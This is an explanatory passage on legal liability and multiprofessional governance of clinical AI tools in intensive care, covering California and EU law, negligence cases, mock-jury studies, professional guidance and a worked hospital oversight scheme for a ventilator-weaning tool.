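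Hospitals opposed the bill until legislators narrowed it. The California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* records its final position as neutral. World Journal reports that the California Medical Association, which represents 50,000 physicians, opposed earlier drafts because they would have banned AI tools too broadly, but was also neutral on the final law. An August analysis by the Medical Board of California still listed the California Radiological Society and America's Physician Groups as opposed unless amended, though the board cautioned that the list might be out of date. The board, which licenses and disciplines physicians, was neutral.

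The sides may have agreed partly because the final text requires so little. Each can interpret "reasonable steps" in its own way until a regulator or court has to decide what it means.

A companion law, Senate Bill 503, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Holland & Knight, it requires developers and deployers of clinical AI to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that could worsen access, care or outcomes for groups such as older people or ethnic minorities, and to reduce that risk. Deployers, such as hospitals, must monitor a tool's effects, and developers must give them documentation on its training data, performance and foreseeable risks. A bedside nurse will see the tool's error rate only if the hospital passes it on.

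### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is more specific about what a person needs to oversee AI. Its oversight rules apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Many ICU decision-support tools are high-risk because they can influence diagnosis or treatment, but de Lazzaro and colleagues note that the classification depends on a system's purpose, autonomy and potential impact. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is generally high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. The Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk.

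Article 14 applies to the provider, usually the developer. It must design the system so that the people overseeing it can do five things:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely

Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies to the deployer, usually the hospital. The hospital must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. It must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers patients even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

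The word "authority" addresses a problem that AB 1979 leaves open. Suppose a hospital assigns a bedside nurse to oversee a closed-loop ventilator, but she has to find a physician before she can switch off the automatic mode. She then lacks the authority the job requires. The hospital could solve this by letting her switch to manual ventilation under a written protocol, or by naming someone else as overseer.

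The hospital may also choose physicians alone, because Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own staff. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biological features, the Act requires, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, but it sets no such rule for a dose of a sedative.

None of these duties applies to clinical AI yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as emergency triage and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the change took effect on 27 July 2026. A tool on the market before its deadline generally falls under the high-risk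 rules only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. An old model that predicts patient deterioration in a private hospital might therefore remain exempt from the duties for years.

Once the obligations in Article 26 of the EU AI Act apply, a deployer that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though each country decides to what extent public bodies can be fined. These fines go to the state, so an injured patient still has to seek compensation under other laws.

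### Recommendations in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no equivalent statute. Its medicines and devices regulator set up a National Commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare, which published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The commission concluded that professionals need clarity about their responsibilities when they use AI (Bone, 2026, *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says*). It also recommended that regulations require standards or oversight for certain devices.

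These recommendations change nobody's duties until the government or a regulator adopts them. Meanwhile, British professionals remain subject to general codes written without AI in mind. The Nursing and Midwifery Council's code, for example, requires nurses to act without delay if they believe patients are at risk, and to escalate their concerns if necessary. A nurse who sees that a dose suggestion is dangerous must therefore speak up, whether it came from a colleague or a computer. The code gives less guidance to a nurse who had no way of knowing that the suggestion was wrong, and clearer rules would matter most in such cases.

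### How negligence law treats a team

A patient who seeks compensation for negligence generally has to prove that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to meet the required standard and so caused an injury. The standard depends on the defendant's role. The Medical Board of California explains that, for a physician in the state, it is the skill, knowledge and care that other reasonably careful physicians would use in similar circumstances. California does not prohibit physicians from using AI, but using it does not lower this standard.

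In the hypothetical ventilator case, a lawyer could make a different claim against each party.

| Party | Standard | Possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | A reasonably careful physician | Relied on the tool's rating without asking about the cough or sedation |
| Respiratory therapist | A reasonably careful therapist | Noticed the weak cough and did not report it |
| Nurse | A reasonably careful nurse | Knew about the sedative and did not report signs of drowsiness |
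| Pharmacist | A reasonably careful pharmacist | Reviewed the order and did not warn that kidney failure would prolong the effect |
| Hospital | A reasonably careful hospital, plus responsibility for its employees' negligence | Introduced the tool without testing it, or gave staff no way to object |
| Developer | Reasonable care, or in some claims a product free of defects | Failed to warn that the tool overrates patients with kidney failure |

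The claim against the pharmacist would be weaker in some places than in others, because some American courts have limited a pharmacist's duty to dispensing the prescription accurately, while others also expect pharmacists to warn of dangers they know about. Courts sometimes used to treat a surgeon as the "captain of the ship", liable for everyone in the operating theatre, but most American states have abandoned or narrowed that doctrine.

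*Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965) shows how one court divided responsibility within a clinical team. A young man lost his leg after a plaster cast cut off its circulation. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the jury could find the hospital negligent because its nurses had not checked the leg often enough. The jury could also have concluded that skilled nurses would have gone to the hospital authorities when the attending physician failed to act. By the same reasoning, a nurse who warns a physician about a dangerous AI recommendation may also need to alert hospital authorities if the physician ignores the warning.

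In the English case *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, so the monitor gave a misleadingly low oxygen reading and staff gave the baby too much oxygen. He had asked a more senior colleague to check his work, but the colleague missed the mistake. In 1986, the Court of Appeal found the senior doctor negligent but excused the junior because he had asked for help. The judges also declined to hold every member of the team to a single standard, because that would require a student nurse to perform like a consultant.

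Two years later, the House of Lords ordered a new trial because the baby's blindness had several possible causes and the evidence had not established that excess oxygen contributed to it. Patients harmed after bad AI advice may also have difficulty proving what caused their injury. If a patient deteriorates after being taken off a ventilator too early, the cause could be the early removal, the lung disease or both.

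Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence. An American hospital usually employs its nurses and therapists, but its physicians may be independent contractors, in which case the hospital is not automatically liable for their negligence. It can still be liable for its own decisions, including which AI it buys and how it trains people to use it.

Developers may face product liability claims, which a patient can sometimes win by proving that the product was defective, without proving that the company was careless. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Drug and device makers can often meet their duty to warn by informing the physician instead of the patient, so a developer may cite a warning in a manual that the bedside nurse never received.

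The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A developer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm, though it may be able to recover part of the money from that person or their employer afterwards. A nurse's failure to notice a defective dose recommendation would therefore not protect the developer from the patient's claim.

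In the United States, how a hospital and a developer split damages depends on the state and on their contract. If a jury sets damages at $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the hospital and 40% to the developer, some states let the patient collect the full sum from the hospital, which must then seek $400,000 from the developer. In other states, the hospital owes only $600,000. If the hospital agreed by contract to cover the developer's losses, it could have to pay the full $1 million regardless of how the jury divided the fault.

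### Few cases and some mock juries

Courts have decided very few cases about injuries from clinical AI. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care AI Tools*, searched American case law and found 51 decisions about physical injuries that plaintiffs attributed to software. They included ordinary software because so few decisions concerned AI. Many malpractice claims end in a confidential settlement, so the small number of decisions does not mean few patients have complained.

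For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer instead asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in one of four versions of a case in which a physician's treatment harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the physician had either followed or rejected the recommendation. Participants judged physicians who followed advice to give standard care more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, physicians who rejected the advice gained no similar advantage.

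The result gives physicians some reason to follow AI advice when it agrees with normal practice. But the participants read short descriptions and decided alone, without hearing experts from both sides or deliberating together, as real jurors do.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. When jurors also learned how often the AI raised false alarms, fewer sided with the patient.

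That last finding matters for deterioration alerts. If a nurse dismisses an alert and the patient collapses, the alert will look like a clear warning in court, though much less so if the jury learns that four out of five such alerts are false. The nurse cannot use that defence if the hospital has never measured its alerts' positive predictive value. However, these experiments were about physicians, and jurors might judge a nurse or therapist differently, particularly one who had followed a physician's order.

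### What professional bodies expect

Associations for different professions agree that AI should support their members' judgement, but they assign different amounts of responsibility to the individual.

In *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (2022), the American Nurses Association says that technology aids nurses' knowledge and skill but cannot replace either. It holds nurses accountable for their practice even when a system or technology fails. This reminds nurses to keep looking at the patient. Taken literally, it could also make a nurse answerable for a failure she could neither detect nor prevent, a situation known as a moral crumple zone. A fairer reading is that she is accountable for how she responded to what she could have known.

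The International Pharmaceutical Federation (FIP), a worldwide body for pharmacists, places an even broader duty on its profession. According to its 2025 policy statement, *Artificial intelligence in pharmacy practice*, pharmacists "must always supervise and validate any AI process" related to healthcare. A ward pharmacist can check whether a recommended dose suits a patient, but seldom has the test data, statistical skills and access to the model's results across many patients needed to validate the process behind it. FIP seems aware of this gap, since it also asks governments to make algorithms more transparent, audit tools after their introduction and establish clear rules on liability, but it does not make pharmacists' duty depend on those reforms.

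In September 2025, the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP), whose members work mainly in hospitals and clinics, replaced its 2020 guidance with *ASHP statement on artificial intelligence in pharmacy* (Bastow, Greszler and colleagues, 2025). In the 2020 statement, ASHP recommended that pharmacists be involved in choosing, testing and monitoring AI that affects the use of medicines. This role fits the profession better than FIP's blanket duty because it gives pharmacists a say before a tool reaches the ward. Both organisations can only make recommendations, so a hospital that leaves its pharmacists out breaks no rule of theirs.

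The American Association for Respiratory Care appears to have no separate statement on AI. Its scope-of-practice statement does not cover what a therapist should do when a decision-support system seems wrong. Respiratory therapists therefore get less guidance from their association than nurses or pharmacists get from theirs, although they work with some of the most automated machines in the hospital.

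The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American physicians, adopted recommendations on AI in 2024. Under these recommendations, a physician who chooses to use AI is responsible for responding appropriately to its advice and should be able to explain a decision to follow it. The recommendations become binding only where a state board adopts or applies them. They are also a poorer fit for a nurse whose hospital turned on an alert for the whole ward than for a physician who chose the tool.

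### When staff can be blamed either way

A second California bill, AB 2575, would have dealt more directly with staff who have responsibility but little power. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, said health workers are in a "double bind" because they may be blamed for following a wrong AI output and punished for overriding it. Newsom vetoed the bill on the same day he signed AB 1979.

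GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) gives the text that the legislature passed. The bill would have barred employers from punishing a worker solely for overriding or relying on an AI output while using professional judgement within their scope of practice. Workers could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner. They would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow hospital policies, except any that required them to accept the AI's output.

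AB 2575 would also have removed a defence available to hospitals and developers. In American law, a superseding cause is a later event that breaks the legal link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. A developer might argue that its wrong dose recommendation did not legally cause an injury because a nurse should have overridden it. Courts might often reject this argument anyway, since a developer can foresee that some nurses will follow its advice, but the bill would have ruled it out. Defendants could still have argued that the nurse shared the fault.

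The California Hospital Association objected in *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* that hospitals could not have acted against a worker who overrode the AI, even if the patient was harmed. The final text did let an employer discipline someone for failing to meet the standard of care, so the objection is overstated. But it would have been hard to separate discipline for poor care from punishment for the override. If a nurse ignored a sepsis alert and the patient died, the hospital would say it disciplined her for poor care, and she would say it punished her for overriding the AI. According to Holland & Knight, Newsom considered the "solely based on" test impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. He supported the bill's aims and urged the legislature to try again.

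An earlier draft of AB 1979 would have required hospitals to tell staff about an AI tool's purpose, known risks and limitations, according to Capitol Weekly in August. The version that reached the governor dropped this requirement. Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association had argued that nurses cannot double-check some tools because they do not know what data the software uses or how it reaches its conclusions. The bill protects nurses' ability to exercise judgement but does not give them a right to that information.

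California nurses still have some protection. State law forbids hospitals from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care, and it prevents companies from escaping liability by claiming that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The law against retaliation would probably protect a nurse who reports that an alert is dangerous, but it may not protect one who overrides the alert without telling anyone, because she has made no complaint.

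## How hospitals organise oversight across professions

California's law and the EU AI Act let hospitals choose which professions oversee their AI. Much of the published guidance does too, and the professions it names depend partly on who wrote it.

### Guidance and its authors

The Joint Commission is the largest accreditor of healthcare organisations in the United States. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) has nearly 3,000 member organisations, including health systems, start-ups and patient groups. In September 2025 they released *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, in which they ask hospitals to set up a governance structure for AI, monitor their tools, report safety events and keep the board informed. The governance team "could include" people with expertise in leadership, compliance, IT, incident reporting, privacy and relevant clinical work, along with representatives of staff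 and patients. This list names no clinical profession, so a hospital could follow it with physicians as the only clinicians on the team.

Hospitals do not have to follow this guidance. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), the Joint Commission had not added it to the accreditation requirements hospitals must meet before they can bill insurers, and many hospitals may find the guidance aspirational. CHAI (2025) announced that more practical playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow. The Joint Commission has since launched the certification, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

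*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (Cecconi, Greco and colleagues, 2025) presents a consensus of 22 experts on AI in intensive care. Its four chairs chose the panel, which reached its recommendations through discussion rather than a formal vote. Cecconi and colleagues want hospitals to form AI committees, and they want boards of clinicians, patients, ethicists and technical experts to review how algorithms behave. They describe the panel as intensivists (ICU physicians), AI researchers, data scientists and other experts, but list no affiliations with departments of nursing, pharmacy or respiratory therapy. They include nurses among the staff who need training, but on control they write, "As intensivists, we should maintain governance of this process."

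A code of conduct from the US National Academy of Medicine, also from 2025, calls for oversight teams that include "clinicians" but does not name nurses. Cary, Russell and colleagues, several of whom work at nursing schools, object in *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* (2026) that such general words can hide what nurses do. They would give nursing leaders a place on the committee alongside physicians, data scientists, IT and compliance staff, and patients or relatives. They also want to hear from pharmacists, social workers and case managers, but do not mention respiratory therapists.

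Intensivists recommend that intensivists lead, and authors from nursing schools recommend more nurses. Both groups may be right about what their own profession contributes, but a hospital should not treat either recommendation as a neutral finding about who oversees AI best.

### Who takes part in decisions

*Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* (Idnay, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed leaders of 36 US medical research institutions about generative AI. Of these, 28 had a formal committee or task force for it, and 34 involved senior leaders in decisions. Nurses took part significantly less often than senior leaders, researchers or IT staff.

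The survey measured involvement in decisions rather than committee membership, and it did not cover models that predict deterioration. Fifteen of the leaders answered only for a research centre, where one would expect few nurses. But the other 21 also answered for an affiliated hospital, so the result suggests that a hospital can have a committee and still seldom consult nurses, its largest profession.

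One radiologist interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* had the impression that many NHS trusts, the organisations that run English hospitals, still lack an oversight committee and "don't know what the committee means and who should be on it".

A nurse on the committee may not know the ward where staff will use the tool. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, makes this point in an interview, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026). He distinguishes nurses who specialise in clinical software from nurses who do the work that the software will change, and thinks a hospital needs both. A hospital redesigning emergency triage, for example, should include a triage nurse. Goettl is discussing nurses, but the same distinction applies to a physician on the committee who no longer works in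 the ICU.

### Buying and testing a tool

Cary and colleagues recommend defining a committee's authority before the hospital selects or pilots any tool. The committee would keep a register of the hospital's models, rate their risk, and require approval before a model moves to each new stage, from design through testing and introduction to monitoring. They cite as a working example Duke Health, which has evaluation checkpoints throughout a tool's life.

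When a hospital buys a clinical AI tool, executives decide whether solving the problem is worth the money, and they sign the contract. An informatics specialist, who sets up and maintains clinical software, questions the developer. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest asking how the developer tested the tool and looked for bias, and whether it will check the tool on patients like the hospital's own. They also advise deciding during contract negotiations who will monitor the tool.

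Bedside staff would ask different questions about the hypothetical tool that rates whether a patient is ready to come off a ventilator. The respiratory therapist would ask whether the model accounts for a weak cough, and the pharmacist would ask how it handles sedatives in patients with kidney failure. The nurse would ask when in the shift the rating appears, and the physician would ask which decision it is supposed to change. If the model ignores cough strength, the hospital would learn before buying it that someone will always have to check the cough by hand.

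The hospital can then run the tool on its own patients without showing staff the ratings. The informatics specialist collects the data, but physicians and therapists have to define what counts as a failure, such as having to reinsert a breathing tube within 48 hours of removing it. Stanford's clinicians made a similar choice when they tested Epic's deterioration model.

Suppose that during the test, 120 patients whom the tool rated as ready come off the ventilator, and 12 need the breathing tube put back. The failure rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 17%, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. If 15 of the 120 have kidney failure and none of them needs the tube again, the true failure rate in that group could still be as high as 18%. This gives the pharmacist good reason to ask for a longer test in those patients. Until it is complete, the committee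 could approve the tool only for patients without kidney failure.

A silent test also misses some of the tool's mistakes. If the tool rates a patient as ready to come off the ventilator but staff wait, nobody finds out whether removing the tube would have worked. A therapist and a physician would have to review a sample of those records and judge whether staff had a good reason to wait.

### Introduction and daily use

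Starting on one unit limits the damage if the hospital has set something up badly. Cary and colleagues recommend first mapping the unit's work with bedside teams and dealing with any extra alerts or handover problems that nurses identify. The nurse manager and the lead therapist can decide with the ICU's physicians who receives the rating and when. For example, they might ask the therapist to record cough strength before the rating appears, so that the rating cannot influence the examination. The informatics specialist can build that sequence into the electronic record. Executives have to pay for the training and for ward cover while staff attend it.

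Once the tool is in use, the physician decides whether to remove the tube, and the others report what they know. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* (Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) offers nurses a seven-part memory aid for this stage. The team came from nursing faculties and a department of medicine, and wrote the aid for nurses alone. Among other things, it instructs nurses to ask whether an output fits their own assessment and to override the output when clinical signs contradict it.

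The aid is at an early stage, and Alqaisi and colleagues have not yet tested whether nurses who use it catch more errors. Thirty-one nursing and healthcare professionals, at least 30 of them in Jordan or Egypt, rated how relevant each part was. On average, 78% of them considered a part relevant, below the 90% threshold the researchers had set. Only one rater reported expertise in critical care.

Some of its advice would be hard to follow at the bedside. It advises nurses to ask whether the developers validated the tool in patients like theirs, and to consult the documentation. A nurse cannot do that properly while caring for a patient who is struggling to breathe. The hospital should answer that question before buying the tool and display the answer beside the rating. The nurse can then concentrate on whether the patient looks as well as the rating implies.

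### Monitoring, incidents and withdrawal

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, explain why careful work at the bedside is not enough. Their framework draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, and applies to many industries. It separates real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the tool or how people use it. A third type, compliance oversight, enforces laws and contracts. In the framework's hospital example, an AI that looks for bleeding on head scans, these jobs go to radiologists, emergency clinicians and clinical safety officers. An ICU would have to decide for itself which of them nurses, pharmacists and therapists should do.

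For systemic oversight, Cary and colleagues propose reviews 30 and 90 days after a tool's introduction and every three months after that. The reviews would cover several measures:

- how well the model separates patients who have the outcome from those who do not
- whether its percentages are accurate, so that about 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome
- whether it works equally well for different groups of patients
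- how many alerts, overrides, near misses and injuries occur
- whether the data or the model's performance has drifted since the tests

Generative AI needs other checks. Ko (2026), a physician in Taiwan, adds tracing each statement to its source, tracking the software's version, and having a person verify the output.

An informatics specialist can calculate most of these figures but may not know what caused them. If more patients need their breathing tubes reinserted, a therapist might recognise that the unit has started using a different breathing trial, and a pharmacist might trace the change to a new sedative. Executives should decide before they see the figures which result would lead them to suspend the tool. Otherwise, having just paid for the software, they may be tempted to explain away a bad result.

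The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend more frequent checks for tools that inform or drive clinical decisions than for administrative tools. They also advise hospitals to treat an unsafe AI recommendation like any other patient safety event, even if it was a near miss. The hospital would record the event internally and, where appropriate, send a de-identified version to an independent organisation that can look for patterns across hospitals. For the event to be reviewed, the informatics specialist has to save what the screen showed and note which software version produced it. The staff who cared for the patient can add what the record leaves out.

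The guidance makes outside reporting voluntary, partly to avoid rules that might hold back innovation. Cecconi and colleagues instead call for mandatory reporting of how AI performs. Voluntary reports can explain how an error happened, but staff leave too many errors unreported for a reliable count. A hospital therefore needs routine measurements whether or not anyone files a report.

Withdrawing a tool gets less attention than the earlier stages. In its section on monitoring, the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance tells hospitals to report continuing errors to their leaders and the developer, but does not say who may switch a tool off. Hospitals do withdraw tools, as UC Davis Health did with the BioButton sensor. Before withdrawing a tool, the hospital has to know what staff will do without it. If therapists have stopped assessing some patients because the software assesses them instead,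 the therapists need to resume before the informatics specialist turns the software off.

### Named duties for the ventilator tool

The following table gives a hypothetical example for an American ICU with respiratory therapists. In ICUs without them, a nurse, physician or physiotherapist would perform the therapist's duties.

| Task | Who does it | Who answers for it | Who must be consulted | Who may stop the removal or the tool |
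|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the tool | Informatics specialist | Chief medical officer | ICU physician, nurse, therapist, pharmacist | AI committee, by refusing approval |
| Test it on local patients | Informatics specialist | ICU medical director | Therapist, pharmacist | AI committee, by refusing approval |
| Assess cough and breathing | Therapist | Therapist | Nurse | Therapist, by holding the removal |
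| Report sedation and alertness | Nurse | Nurse | Pharmacist | Nurse, by holding the removal |
| Check for drugs that clear slowly | Pharmacist | Pharmacist | Nurse | Pharmacist, by holding the removal |
| Order the removal | ICU physician | ICU physician | Therapist, nurse, pharmacist | Senior physician on call, by deciding a dispute |
| Compare ratings with outcomes | Informatics specialist | ICU medical director | Lead therapist, nurse manager, pharmacist | ICU medical director, by suspending the tool |
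| Review an incident | Patient safety officer | Chief medical officer | Everyone who cared for the patient | Patient safety officer, by suspending the tool |
| Withdraw the tool | Informatics specialist | Chief medical officer | ICU staff, AI committee | Chief medical officer, permanently |

Only one person is accountable for each task, though someone else may carry it out. For instance, an informatics specialist can run the local test, but the ICU medical director has to decide whether the results are good enough to use the AI on patients.

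One objection is enough to start a hold, which delays the removal until the senior physician on call decides. A hold does not let a therapist cancel a physician's order, and it would not apply in an emergency such as a blocked tube.

The duties assigned in the table would not work at night if the hospital has no pharmacist on duty. The hospital would have to name a substitute, such as a pharmacist on call, or let staff use the tool for patients with kidney failure only during the day. Assigning the check to an absent pharmacist is worse than assigning it to nobody, because the physician may believe that someone has done it.

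### Making a stop procedure work

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada, got help only because a physician happened to overhear the argument. So that staff don't have to rely on chance, a hospital can name someone to contact in a dispute. This person should not be involved in the dispute, and staff on every shift should know how to reach them.

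The contact also needs a deadline for responding, because the Mayo Clinic study showed that a call for help does not always bring someone to the bedside. If the senior physician has 30 minutes to respond to a hold, the therapist knows when to call the next person. The hospital must also decide what happens during the wait. A patient who is stable on a ventilator can usually stay on it for another half hour, but a patient with suspected sepsis may need treatment sooner, so one default would not suit every tool.

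The limit reduces the extra time patients spend on a ventilator because of unnecessary holds. If staff objected needlessly to 14% of sound ratings, as in the earlier calculation with three checkers, an ICU that removes 40 tubes a month based on sound ratings would have about six unnecessary holds a month. At 30 minutes each, these would add three hours on a ventilator in total. If each hold lasted until the next morning's round, they could add several days.

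Staff also need protection from reprisal, even when their objection turns out to be wrong. If a hospital protects only those who prove correct, people will keep quiet unless they are sure, and a therapist can seldom be sure that a weak cough will cause trouble. This protection matters most in teams where staff already feel unsafe speaking up. It should not cover careless work, so a reviewer would ask whether the therapist examined the patient and gave a reason for the hold, rather than whether the patient later did well.

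Finally, someone has to tell the person who reported a problem what came of it. If a nurse reports that a rating did not account for heavy sedation, she should learn whether the model lacks that information, whether a colleague recorded the dose late, or whether she misunderstood the display. The answer helps her judge the next rating and gives her a reason to report again, which she may not do if she hears nothing about her first report. Her colleagues need the same answer because they use the same tool.

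### What the arrangement costs

The most obvious burden is staff time. If a committee of 12 meets for two hours a month and each member spends another two hours preparing, it uses 576 hours a year, roughly a third of one full-time job. Executives can usually fit meetings into their working day, but a bedside nurse or therapist can attend only if someone else looks after their patients. Cary and colleagues therefore recommend protected time for nurse leaders. A hospital that wants to draw on the knowledge of bedside staff would need to give them protected time too.

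Small hospitals may lack the resources for a separate committee. The Joint Commission and CHAI allow them to use existing quality and safety structures instead. One of the British radiologists proposed governing AI across a network of hospitals so that each trust would not have to find its own experts. Another warned that directives from above may not match what is useful locally. A network could test a ventilator tool once for all its members, but each ICU would still have to decide who checks the patient's cough.

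Committees also delay the introduction of tools. If a tool needs four approvals from a committee that meets once a month, at least three months will pass between the first approval and the last. Such a delay could lead to deaths if the tool is as effective as CONCERN appeared to be in its trial, but it could also give the hospital time to discover how many cases a tool like the early version of Epic's sepsis model misses. The committee cannot know in advance which kind of tool it has, so it makes sense to reserve the slowest process for tools that can harm patients quickly and to approve a scheduling aid in fewer steps.

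Token membership is hard to see in a budget. A nurse may have a seat but no vote, no access to the test results and no training in how to read them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that hospitals rarely require knowledge of AI for governance roles, and argues that people should be trained before they can approve tools. A demanding version of this rule, applied to every member, could exclude the people who know the ward. A therapist needs to understand error rates and confidence intervals but does not need to know how to secure a database, as long as another member does. Hospitals could use the minutes as a simple test of whether membership is real, by counting how often an objection from a nurse, pharmacist or therapist changed a decision.

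With so many people involved, it can also be unclear who has the last word. Cary and colleagues note that the National Academy of Medicine's code does not assign decision rights to particular roles, so each hospital must assign them itself. In the illustration, the senior physician on call settles disputes about one patient, and the chief medical officer has the final say on the tool. Physicians therefore control both decisions, which a nurse or therapist might reasonably dislike. A hospital could instead give the final say on the tool to a chief nursing officer. Either arrangement is safer than leaving the decision unassigned, because two executives might then each assume that the other will act.

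### Committee membership and patient outcomes

None of the guidance or surveys above shows that committees that include more professions let through fewer AI errors or improve patients' outcomes. Idnay and colleagues asked who took part in decisions but did not compare the results. Cary and colleagues acknowledge that few comparative studies have measured what nurses add when they help design a tool.

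Cary and colleagues cite Epic's sepsis model as evidence that patients may come to harm when a tool does not reflect frontline work. However, the independent test they cite measured the model's accuracy and did not examine who had designed or approved it, so it cannot show that involving more nurses would have prevented the failure. They also cite CONCERN as an example of nursing leadership improving a model, but the trial did not compare a nurse-led project with a physician-led one.

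Cary and colleagues suggest local evaluations, including stepped-wedge trials, in which units adopt a change at different times so that researchers can compare those that have it with those still waiting. A group of hospitals could randomise the order in which their existing committees add bedside staff. Researchers would count the faults each committee found before a tool's introduction and those that emerged only afterwards, and would also measure delays and staff time. Because the change would apply to whole hospitals rather than individual patients, the study would need many hospitals to detect an effect on deaths or injuries.

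A single hospital could ask each committee member to list concerns about a tool privately before the meeting. After a year, it could check which concerns had proved correct and whether anyone else had raised them. If the therapists' correct concerns nearly always appeared on the physicians' lists too, the therapists' places on the committee would be hard to justify by error detection alone.
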